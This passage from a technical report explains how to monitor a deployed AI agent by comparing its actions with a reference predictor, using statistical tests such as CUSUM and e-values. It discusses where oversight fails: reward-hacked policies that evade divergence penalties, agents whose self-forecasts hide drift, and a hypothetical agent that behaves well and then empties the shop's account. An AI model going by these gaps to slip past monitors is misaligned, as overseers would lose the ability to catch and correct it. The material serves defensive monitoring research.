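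On τ²-bench, the 32B model reproduced only 65% of its own actions, partly because language models are random by design. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the choices more varied, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable token.

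Xu and colleagues recorded the agent's actions on τ²-bench at a temperature of 0.6, then replayed the same situations at 0. The 97% figures for OpenAGI and TaskBench are for an agent with the randomness switched off. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 because most providers set it as the default, so a deployed agent may well be less predictable than those two figures suggest.

Randomness puts a ceiling on any reference that makes a single guess. For an agent with policy π(a | h), the best guess is the most likely action, and

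P(best guess matches) = max π(a | h)

P(independent copy matches) = Σ π(a | h)²

where the copy also draws its action at random. Suppose the refund agent faces an unclear complaint, and asks for a photo 60% of the time and looks up the order 40% of the time. A predictor that always says "photo" is right 60% of the time. A perfect copy is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A small model that has learned the agent's habits can therefore match an unsteady agent better than the agent's own double does. In *LEAP*, a predictor with 4 billion parameters reached 70% on τ²-bench, above the 65% of the replay, although the gap is about as large as the statistical error.

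Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

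Rounding can make an unchanged model answer the same request differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers up. The answer to one request therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

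Run alone at temperature 0, the agent in *LEAP* repeated every decision on every task. When the server checked several predictions at once, 96% of OpenAGI runs still made the same decisions as the agent running alone, but only 34% of BFCL runs and about 1% of τ²-bench runs did. On BFCL and τ²-bench, the agent reasons for ten seconds or more before each step, which gives a small difference more room to grow. Batching was the main cause of the mismatches but not the only one. When the server handled one request at a time, 8 of 20 τ²-bench runs matched, instead of none. Scores changed much less than decisions did. In the main τ²-bench comparison, 37 of 40 tasks received the same score whether the agent ran alone or the server checked predictions.

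Software can keep the additions in the same order every time. With Thinking Machines Lab's version, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which one request that needed a fixed order cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. A shop that replays the day's complaints at night on cheaper machines should therefore expect the change of machines alone to cause some mismatches.

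These mismatches are fairly predictable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise mostly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly affects those close to 0 or 1. A reference that reports probabilities can therefore give less weight to steps where the agent was undecided. Bai and colleagues' predictions offer some support for this. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the model gave the tool's name an average probability of 0.90 when its early answer was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On τ²-bench with reasoning turned off, however, the probability was about 0.98 in both cases, so it did not help identify wrong answers.

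### Whether a model can predict itself

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could predict its own next tool call before reasoning about it. On airline-booking tasks, Qwen3-4B predicted 37% of its own calls, while smaller models from the same family predicted 25% and 17%. The pattern was the same for a newer model family and on a search benchmark.

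This does not show that the model has special knowledge of itself, because it was also the largest predictor in the comparison. The results in *LEAP* also suggest caution. On τ²-bench, the 32B model without its reasoning matched 43% of its own normal decisions, while the trained 0.6B model matched 64% of them. Two systems with identical weights can behave quite differently if only one reasons before acting.

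Researchers disagree about whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the earlier dispute. One group found that models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. Another found that any model predicts similar models well, and that a model's success in predicting itself is just the extreme case of this.

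In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine kinds of behavior, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model how often it would show each behavior in various conditions, and correlated the answers with what it did. Even when the models could read the exact test questions, the correlation was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When the same models answered about "capable AI agents in general", it was 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves correlated with the target model's behavior at 0.35. A record of past behavior helped, but an outside model used it better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). The models also understated their harmful behavior.

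In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their response. The training worked, but a different model trained on the same data did equally well. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

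The studies measure different things, so they may conflict less than they seem to. A model's explanation of one answer could be informative even if the model cannot predict how often it gives in to pressure. For monitoring, an outside predictor with good logs has little or no disadvantage compared with the agent predicting itself. Asking the agent what it would do is a poor substitute for either logs or a second run.

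### What a closer reference costs

A full copy of the agent, with its reasoning, is the best predictor in most of these measurements, but running it roughly doubles the total computation. Turning off the copy's reasoning reduces the computation but makes its predictions much worse on support tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the two planning benchmarks, the copy without reasoning still took 3.3 to 4 times as long per prediction as the trained 0.6B model. The small model used about a tenth of one graphics processor's memory and trained in minutes.

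Letting the reference read the agent's reasoning also makes it less independent of the agent. Bai and colleagues repeated their early-answer test on GAIA at several points in the model's reasoning. At the start, 8% of the predicted arguments were exactly right. The figure was 61% after four fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. A monitor could get the same improvement by giving its reference the agent's reasoning, but by that point the reasoning has usually settled what the agent will do. If the refund agent decides in its reasoning not to ask for a photo, a reference that reads this will predict an immediate refund, and the monitor will find no mismatch.

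Ji and colleagues went further and trained a single model both to do its tasks and to forecast its own calls. This raised Qwen3-4B's average forecasting accuracy to 61%, from 44% after a preparatory round of training, without making it worse at its tasks. The design is good for saving time but would be close to useless for monitoring, since an agent that had started to skip photos could forecast the skipping accurately.

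A small predictor that the shop trains at launch and never updates is more independent in this respect, because nothing the agent does later can change its predictions. But those predictions will fail to match the agent's behavior on perhaps every third or fourth step of ordinary work, and more often whenever the work changes.

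## Measuring divergence in actions, states and outcomes

The simplest way to measure how far an agent has moved from its reference is to count mismatches, but this weights them all equally. Searching for "mugs blue" instead of "blue mugs" counts as much as refunding $1,200 for a $12 mug. A monitor can instead compare finer data, such as the probabilities behind the chosen actions, or coarser data, such as the shop's accounts at the end of the week.

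| What the monitor compares | Example at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | A 40% chance of refunding at once, against the reference's 1% | Small differences that add up over many steps |
| Chosen actions | A refund where the reference predicted a photo request | Whether the choice was a close call |
| Sequences of actions | Lookup and refund, against lookup, photo and refund | Whether the difference had any effect |
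| Situations reached | The share of claims paid with no photo on file | How the agent got there |
| Final outcomes | The total paid out in a week | Errors that cancel out |

Finer comparisons can reveal a change sooner, sometimes before anything has gone wrong, but coarser ones measure something closer to what the shop cares about. The finest comparison also needs the most access, because it uses the probabilities of the agent's actions. A shop that rents its agent may receive only the actions, and would then have to estimate the probabilities by running the agent many times on the same complaint.

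### When two actions count as the same

A rule that matches commands by how similar their text is would get both of the following pairs wrong. On Linux, `rm -r logs` and `find logs -delete` look different, but both delete the folder "logs" and everything in it. The commands `rm -r ./logs` and `rm -r /logs` differ by one dot, but the first deletes a folder inside the current project and the second deletes a folder at the top level of the file system.

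People who train and test agents face the same problem when they compare an agent's actions with a model solution. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), a training method for tool-calling agents, two calls match if they name the same tool and every argument in the model solution appears with the same value. The agent may add optional arguments and make the calls in a different order. This could be too lenient for the shop. If its refund tool refunded the purchase price unless the call specified an amount, a predicted refund for order 1182 with no amount would match an actual refund for that order with the amount set to $1,200.

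A rule can also be too strict. *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that an agent can often make independent read-only calls in any order, and that parameters such as "limit" can vary between equally good runs. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use live tool servers, therefore checks whether a run achieved certain effects, and lists the tools that could achieve each one. Of its 4,651 such checkpoints, 15.5% accept two or more tools, and some accept as many as twelve. At those checkpoints, a monitor that compared tool names could flag a good choice.

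Other benchmarks, such as τ²-bench, check only the final state of the database and the final reply, because many sequences of calls can satisfy the same request (*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, 2026). This suits a test of competence, but it would often miss the fault in the refund agent. When an honest customer reports a broken mug, the refund puts the same amount in the same account with or without a photo.

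A language model can also judge whether two runs are equivalent. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a judge reads two full transcripts and decides whether they reach the same outcome for the purposes of the task. A run's score is the share of repeated runs that the judge considers equivalent to it. The judge does not receive the hidden task instructions or the test score, so this method measures consistency rather than correctness. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) uses a similar judge to compare pairs of commands. One version receives only the commands, and another also receives their outputs. To use the second version, a monitor would have to run the predicted command in an isolated copy of the system.

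The shop probably needs a mixed rule. It could ignore the wording of searches and the order of lookups, but compare the amount and the receiving account exactly. Someone has to decide in advance which arguments matter, so a monitor with a matching rule still depends partly on hand-written judgments about what could go wrong.

### Three ways to compare probabilities

If the monitor has both policies' action probabilities, it can measure the distance between the policies even when they choose the same action. It should first add up the probabilities of all calls that its matching rule treats as one action. Below, π(a | h) is again the agent's policy, and ρ(a | h) is the reference's.

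The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a | h) ln( π(a | h) / ρ(a | h) )

KL(π ‖ ρ) compares the agent's action distribution π with the reference's distribution ρ. It penalizes the agent for taking actions to which the reference gives almost no probability, and the penalty has no upper limit. If the reference gives an action a probability of 0 and the agent sometimes takes it, the divergence is infinite. Reversing the order gives KL(ρ ‖ π), which penalizes the agent for dropping actions that the reference often takes. Both are measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm.

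The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, m = ½(π + ρ):

JS(π, ρ) = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(ρ ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence counts actions the agent has started taking and actions it has stopped taking symmetrically. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a single action with zero probability in the reference simulation cannot dominate the result.

The Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, compares square roots:

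H(π, ρ) = √( ½ Σ (√π(a | h) − √ρ(a | h))² )

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of action probabilities, so it gives more weight to a change in a rare action than to an equal change in a common one. Raising an action's probability from 0.1% to 1% changes its square root about eleven times as much as raising it from 50% to 50.9%. Pan and colleagues used distances of this kind to score their traffic policies.

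The table applies all three to invented cases. In the refund case, the agent's other probabilities are 56% for a photo request and 4% for another lookup.

| Change | KL(π ‖ ρ) | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds at once 40% of the time, reference 1% | 1.18 | 0.144 | 0.41 |
| Agent deletes a file 1% of the time, reference 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.0021 | 0.048 |
| Agent deletes a file 1% of the time, reference one in a million | 0.082 | 0.0035 | 0.070 |

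The agent behaves identically in the last two rows, and only the reference's estimate of a very rare event differs. Yet the KL divergence is almost six times as large, while the other two measures grow by less than 70%. The estimate is also likely to be poor, because a small predictor trained on about a thousand recorded actions, like the one in *LEAP*, has very little basis for distinguishing a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

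### Small differences over many steps

The deletion in the second row looks harmless next to the refund change. The calculation is

KL = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

per step. But agents often take many steps, and over 100 of them the chance of at least one deletion is

agent: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

reference: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

An average over steps hides this, because it stays at 0.014 however long the run is. A sum grows with the run, and if the steps are independent, it equals the KL divergence of the whole run, about 1.4 nats. But the sum would be the same if the agent had instead become slightly more likely to write "Hi" than "Hello", because the formulas include only the probabilities of actions, not their effects.

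The KL divergence also measures how fast evidence of the change builds up. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the changed policy over the reference, the monitor needs ln 20, or about 3, nats of evidence. At 0.014 nats a step, that takes about 210 steps on average, during which the agent deletes about two files. When the actions are rare and nobody can undo them, a statistical comparison tends to detect the change only after the damage is done.

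### Comparing the situations an agent reaches

State occupancy is the distribution of situations that a policy visits when it acts for itself. For a run of fixed length, it is simply the share of time spent in each situation. Suppose the file in the example is unique and has no backup. Averaged over the 100 steps, the agent spends 37% of its time in the situation "file missing", and the reference 5%. The formal definition also covers runs with no fixed end:

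μ_π(s) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ · 1[s_t = s] ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, and the bracket equals 1 when that situation is s and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. E is the average over many runs. A more detailed version counts pairs of situations and actions.

The best-known argument for comparing occupancy comes from research on training. A common way to prevent reward hacking is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever its action probabilities depart from those of a trusted base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, revised 2025) proposes penalizing differences in occupancy instead.

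One of their test environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin, and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on this reward could give only slightly less insulin at a time, keeping its action probabilities close to the base policy's, and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

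Penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy there. On the true objective, in thousands of points, the base policy scored −72.6, a policy trained without any penalty scored −599, and the best policy trained with an action penalty scored −73.4. The best policy trained with an occupancy penalty scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true objective. A pandemic simulation showed a similar pattern, with a smaller gain. In traffic control, however, action penalties also worked well, and clearly better than one occupancy penalty that counted situations but not actions.

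Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that the weakness is general. For a broad family of action penalties, including KL, they constructed a small environment in which a policy does better than the base policy after the penalty but worse on the true objective. The two policies differ in a single situation, where one action leads to a bad state that the policy can never leave. The base policy takes this action with a tiny probability at each step, and the other policy takes it with twice that probability. If the probability shrinks while the effective length of the run grows to match, the divergence between the policies' actions approaches zero. In the part of the environment where they differ, however, the base policy spends half its time in the bad state and the other policy about two thirds.

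This reasoning concerns the effects of small differences in actions, so it applies to monitoring as much as to training. Occupancy is hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish situations reached by one policy from those reached by the other, and derived the divergence from its outputs. A shop could train the same kind of classifier on this month's claims and those from the month after launch.

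The scores are weak evidence about monitoring because they measure how well a penalized policy performed, not how often a monitor would catch a bad policy or flag a good one. The researchers could also run both policies in a simulator as often as they liked. An open-loop reference never reaches situations of its own, so it has no occupancy to compare. The shop would need a closed-loop simulation or logs from a period when it trusted the agent, and its customers may have changed since those logs were recorded.

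When an agent works in text and a "situation" is the complete text so far, only one sequence of words leads to each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence between occupancies equals the discounted sum of the step-by-step KL divergences, so comparing situations adds nothing to comparing actions step by step. The shop therefore has to group conversations into broader situations, such as "refund paid, no photo on file", and the quality of the comparison depends on how well it groups them.

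### What driving research found

Self-driving car researchers have tested whether open-loop error predicts closed-loop performance. In their open-loop tests, a model plans the next few seconds of driving from a recorded scene, and a program scores the plan, often by comparing it with what the human driver did. In closed-loop tests, the model drives in a simulator.

The simplest open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. It has predicted closed-loop performance poorly. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 planning programs and found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop scores. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven models and found a rank correlation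 of −0.36. Smaller errors tended to go with better driving, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance with so few models, and the model with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score.

Open-loop scores work much better when they measure a plan's consequences. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop performance and a score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar factors. In work by Cao and colleagues, a score of this type accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop results. This rose to 80% when they also tested each program from nearby positions it might have reached through its own errors. A shop could similarly test its agent on slightly altered histories, such as one in which the agent has already promised a refund.

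*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together across models of one design that differed in size and training. The report attributes contrary findings to comparisons between models of different designs. This explanation is reasonable, and it might favor using an earlier version of the same agent as the reference. But Waymo's closed-loop test also counted a drive as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Similarity to the human was therefore part of the outcome, which makes the agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results less surprising.

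Large errors may be more informative than small ones. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest open-loop error was also the worst closed-loop driver, but the best model on one test was not the best on the other. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate predictions of other road users' movements did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, prediction models with up to 86% fewer parameters led to equal or better driving.

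In the newest results, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026, *LaWanle*) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully in open-loop tests, but passed only 9% to 68% when they drove in simulators, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient there.

Part of the reason is that the models reached situations that no human driver had put them in. Inside junctions, one model's plan strayed more than a meter from the human path in 2% to 3% of recorded frames, but in 12% of frames when the model was driving. Gao and colleagues also moved the car as it entered a junction. Rotating it by 4 degrees toward its more sensitive side made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Shifting it sideways by 5 centimeters caused one failure in 176 runs. How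 much a small deviation matters depends on what it affects, as with a changed argument in a tool call.

Closed-loop results are also an imperfect standard. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a plan into steering. All these studies compare how well different models drive, whereas a monitor has to detect a change in one agent. Still, the studies suggest that low step-by-step divergence is weak evidence that the agent's outcomes are unchanged.

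### Difference without a sign

A large divergence is also hard to interpret because it shows how much the agent differs from the reference, but not whether the agent is better or worse. An agent can diverge because it has learned to spot forged photos or because it has stopped asking for photos.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how serious this problem is in four small grid games. In one of them, diamonds earn a point and rocks lose one, but a switch makes the rocks pay ten points although the designers still want diamonds. For each game, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward, and an improved policy trained on the true objective. They then scored each policy by

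score = observed reward − λ × distance from the safe policy

where distance meant a divergence between occupancies. They checked whether any positive weight λ would rank the improved policy above the other two. The weight has to be small enough not to cancel out the real improvement, but large enough to sink the hack. With made-up numbers, suppose the safe policy earns 10, the improved policy earns 14 at a distance of 4, and the hack earns 30 at a distance of 6. The improved policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 1, and beats the hack only if λ is above 8, so no weight works.

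The table shows how many of the ten training runs had a suitable weight. The researchers turned the learned values into two kinds of policy. The "graded" policy gives better actions higher probabilities, and the "mostly best" policy takes the best action except for an occasional random one. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence penalizes situations that are rare under the safe policy more heavily than KL does, and the researchers used its square root.

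| Game | Graded, √χ² | Graded, KL | Mostly best, √χ² | Mostly best, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. The results also depended heavily on how the policies made random choices, which has nothing to do with their aims. These are toy games, and Opryshko and colleagues were arguing for a rival method. Their test also doesn't show how often the hack was closer to the safe policy than the real improvement was, and those cases would mislead a monitor that uses distance alone. But it does show that even occupancy, the better measure in *Correlated Proxies*, often can't separate the hack from the real improvement when combined with the observed reward.

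A reference can be more useful when someone judges the differences it reveals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the diabetes, pandemic and traffic simulations again, along with a grid game. A simulated judge that knew the true objective compared pairs of runs, one from the trained policy and one from a reference policy, and chose the better run in each pair. Correcting the reward with these choices worked better than keeping the policy close to the reference. It worked well even when the reference was an untrained policy that acted at random, because the reference only had to provide a contrast. At the shop, the judge would be the reviewer, whose knowledge of the true objective is imperfect.

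Gao and colleagues' driving experiments show why the direction of a divergence matters as well as its size. They took 71 turns that models had failed and rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles, but left or right at random, rescued 3. A monitor that measured only the size of the rotation would have scored the two changes the same.

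## From divergence to alarms: thresholds, false alarms and review

Someone has to decide how large a divergence must be before a person reviews the case. If the threshold is low, the shop's reviewer spends the day reading about harmless refunds, but if it is high, the agent can give away money for months before anyone notices.

### Why flagging every mismatch fails

The simplest rule sends a task to review as soon as one step differs from the prediction. Suppose the reference mispredicts an unchanged agent with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that the rule flags a task of n steps is then

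1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The small predictor in *LEAP* had a mismatch rate of about 25% at best with the paper's main agent. At that rate, a rule that flags any task with at least one mismatch would flag 99.7% of unchanged 20-step tasks. At 3%, the rate of a full copy on the planning benchmarks, it would still flag 46%. For the rule to flag only 5%, the reference could make no more than one wrong prediction in about 390 steps.

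Real mismatches probably cluster, because an odd complaint makes several steps in a row hard to predict. More tasks would then have no mismatch, so the true shares of tasks with at least one would be somewhat lower, but still far too high for a shop that wants to read a few cases a week.

Requiring more mismatches per task helps with large changes. A rule that requires ten mismatches in 20 steps flags 1.4% of unchanged tasks at a mismatch rate of 25%, and 59% of tasks once the rate has risen to 50%. But it flags only 4.8% after a rise to 30%, because one task doesn't contain enough evidence to reveal a change that small.

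### Adding up evidence with a cumulative sum

To find smaller changes, the monitor has to carry evidence over from one task to the next. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its update rule as

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln( f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t) )), with W₀ = 0

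Here x_t is the latest observation, f₀ gives its probability if nothing has changed, and f₁ gives its probability after the change the monitor is designed to detect. The alarm sounds when W_t reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the normal mismatch rate is 25% and the monitor is set to detect a rise to 50%. A mismatch adds ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, and a match adds ln(0.50/0.75), or −0.41. Two mismatches bring the score to 1.39, and four matches then bring it back to zero. The score falls on average when the agent hasn't changed, so without the floor at zero, months of good behavior would push it so far down that a later fault would take months to bring it back up.

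The threshold depends on how many false alarms the shop will accept. As *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains, b = ln γ is high enough to make the average time between false alarms at least γ steps. For one false alarm per million steps, b is 13.8. The average delay before the monitor detects a real change is then roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / KL(f₁ ‖ f₀)

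where KL is the divergence from the previous section, now between the mismatch rates after and before the change.

| Mismatch rate before | Mismatch rate after | KL per step | Steps to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.144 | 96 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0064 | 2,160 |
| 3% | 28% | 0.41 | 34 |
| 3% | 8% | 0.030 | 460 |

A more accurate reference therefore produces fewer mismatches and lets the monitor detect any increase sooner. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms from one per million steps to one per billion makes detection only 50% slower.

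Xie and colleagues report that, as the permitted false-alarm rate becomes small, no test has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. But that result assumes independent observations and a known change. When mismatches cluster, one badly misunderstood complaint can push the score up many times, so false alarms will be more frequent than the formula predicts. And if the monitor is tuned to detect a rise to 50% but the rate rises only to 30%, the score falls by about 0.08 per step on average, and the wait for an alarm grows from 2,160 steps to tens of thousands. A careful operator would run several scores, each tuned to a different size of change.

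### Where to count

How well this works for the shop depends on which steps go into the score. Suppose the shop handles 500 claims a week, at 20 steps each. A million steps then take almost two years. If the agent stops asking for photos altogether, that changes one step in 20, and the mismatch rate rises from 25% to about 30%. The alarm comes after roughly 108 claims, or a day and a half.

Now suppose the agent skips the photo in only one claim in ten. The mismatch rate rises to about 25.5%, and detection takes about 208,000 steps, or 21 weeks. By then the agent has issued about a thousand refunds without a photo. Detection is this slow because ordinary mismatches at the other 19 steps obscure the evidence.

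A separate score for the photo step would detect the change much sooner. At that step, the reference agent issues an immediate refund in 1% of cases, while the deployed agent now does so in 10%. With the same threshold of 13.8, the monitor would detect this after about 96 claims, about ten of them refunded without a photo.

Experiments on a related kind of monitoring support this. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitored the scores that language-model judges gave a product's answers, and made the answers worse on only one topic. When the decline was mild, a single test on the pooled scores never detected it, but separate tests for each topic did. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to rise, though only slightly. Watching 20 streams instead of one adds ln 20, or about 3, to a CUSUM threshold.

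Scores that accumulate over many steps are not much use against a single disastrous action. If CUSUM is set to give one false alarm per million steps, it would take about 980 steps to detect the rise in file deletions from the previous section, and the agent would delete about ten files in that time. An agent could also behave exactly as predicted for a year and then transfer the shop's entire balance.

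To do that, the monitor has to check each action by itself. Xie and colleagues describe an older method, the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation with a threshold. It is worse than CUSUM at finding small, lasting changes, but for a given false-alarm rate it has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. The shop needs both methods and should reserve the immediate check for actions that could do serious damage on their own. For example, a $1,200 refund should wait for approval even if the score is zero.

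### Thresholds from past scores

CUSUM needs the probability of each observation under normal conditions. A conformal threshold needs only a collection of past scores from a period when everything was normal. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, set such a threshold for a digital twin of Melbourne's pedestrian traffic. For n past scores and a target false-alarm rate α, it is

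η = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest past score

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 normal claims and a target of 1%, the shop would take the 990th smallest score and flag any new claim that scored higher. If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, whatever the distribution of scores looks like.

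This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. If the shop collected its scores in October, the assumption fails in December, when people return gifts without an order number and write angrier messages. The reference predicts those claims less accurately, so more than 1% of them exceed the threshold even though the agent hasn't changed. The guarantee also applies to only one score at a time. If the shop applied a 1% threshold at every step, it would flag about 18% of 20-step claims, so it should give each whole claim a single score.

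Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the second half of 2022 and tested it on the next two years, with no attacks. They set a target of alarms in 1% of hours, but alarms occurred in 2.4%, and the rate varied between 1.1% and 4.1%. The calibration period contained no data from January to June, which may partly explain why the rate exceeded the target. An adaptive version, which adjusted the threshold after every hour according to whether the alarm had sounded, produced alarms in 1.1% of hours.

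They also replayed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the streets emptied. During the first month, the ordinary threshold flagged 68% of hours and the adaptive one 42%. Over the whole period of about 19 months, they flagged 27% and 6%. A deployed language model can depart from its calibration data in more ways than a street can. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions changes in the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy.

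### Checking at every step

Repeating a statistical test can produce far more false alarms than its stated rate suggests, because that rate applies to a single test and each repetition adds another chance of error. Li reran a standard test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, every time a new observation arrived. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing ever changed. In a set of 60 streams that did contain a change, 16 alarms came before the change.

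E-values allow continuous checking. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from an observation, whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes how a monitor multiplies them over time:

M_t = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_t

and raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. If nothing changes, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it.

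The usual explanation is a betting game. The monitor starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the agent has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. Nobody can expect to profit from a fair game, so if the agent hasn't changed, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. Reaching $100 is therefore good evidence that the agent has changed.

With the mismatch rates used above, a mismatch multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.25 = 2, and a match multiplies it by 0.50/0.75 = ⅔. For an unchanged agent, the expected multiplier is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 1, which satisfies the definition. If the mismatch rate is 50% from the start, the product of the multipliers passes 100 after about 32 steps.

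These factors are the CUSUM increments before taking logarithms, but the guarantees differ. CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur but will eventually raise one, whereas the product of e-values limits the chance of ever raising one. In this simple form, the product can keep shrinking toward zero. After 100 ordinary steps it has typically shrunk to about two millionths, and a change at that point takes about 123 steps to detect instead of 32. Li's monitor reduces this loss by using earlier observations to set each bet, so the bets stay small while nothing seems to be changing.

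The guarantee holds only if the monitor uses the correct probabilities for normal behavior. If the Christmas rush raises an unchanged agent's mismatch rate to 30%, each e-value averages 1.07 instead of 1, and the limit on false alarms no longer applies.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to agents. It uses a verifier, a model that scores an agent's unfinished run, to test whether the run is heading for failure. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded. The main method stayed within its false-alarm limit on every dataset. A variant that relied on the theoretical guarantee stayed within the limit on one dataset but exceeded it on two others, probably because of errors in the estimated probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a threshold calibrated on past runs gives a weaker guarantee, which holds for most calibration samples but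 not all. In return, it can detect more problems.

### When bad cases are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the cases it is looking for are rare enough. The share of alarms that are real is

P(bad | alarm) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

where b is now the share of cases that are bad, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake greatly outnumber the sick.

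Axelsson then made the same calculation for a small computer network, assuming a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, 58% of alarms are correct if the detector catches 70% of the intrusion records, and about two thirds are correct if it catches all of them. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are correct, even with perfect detection. When bad cases are this rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

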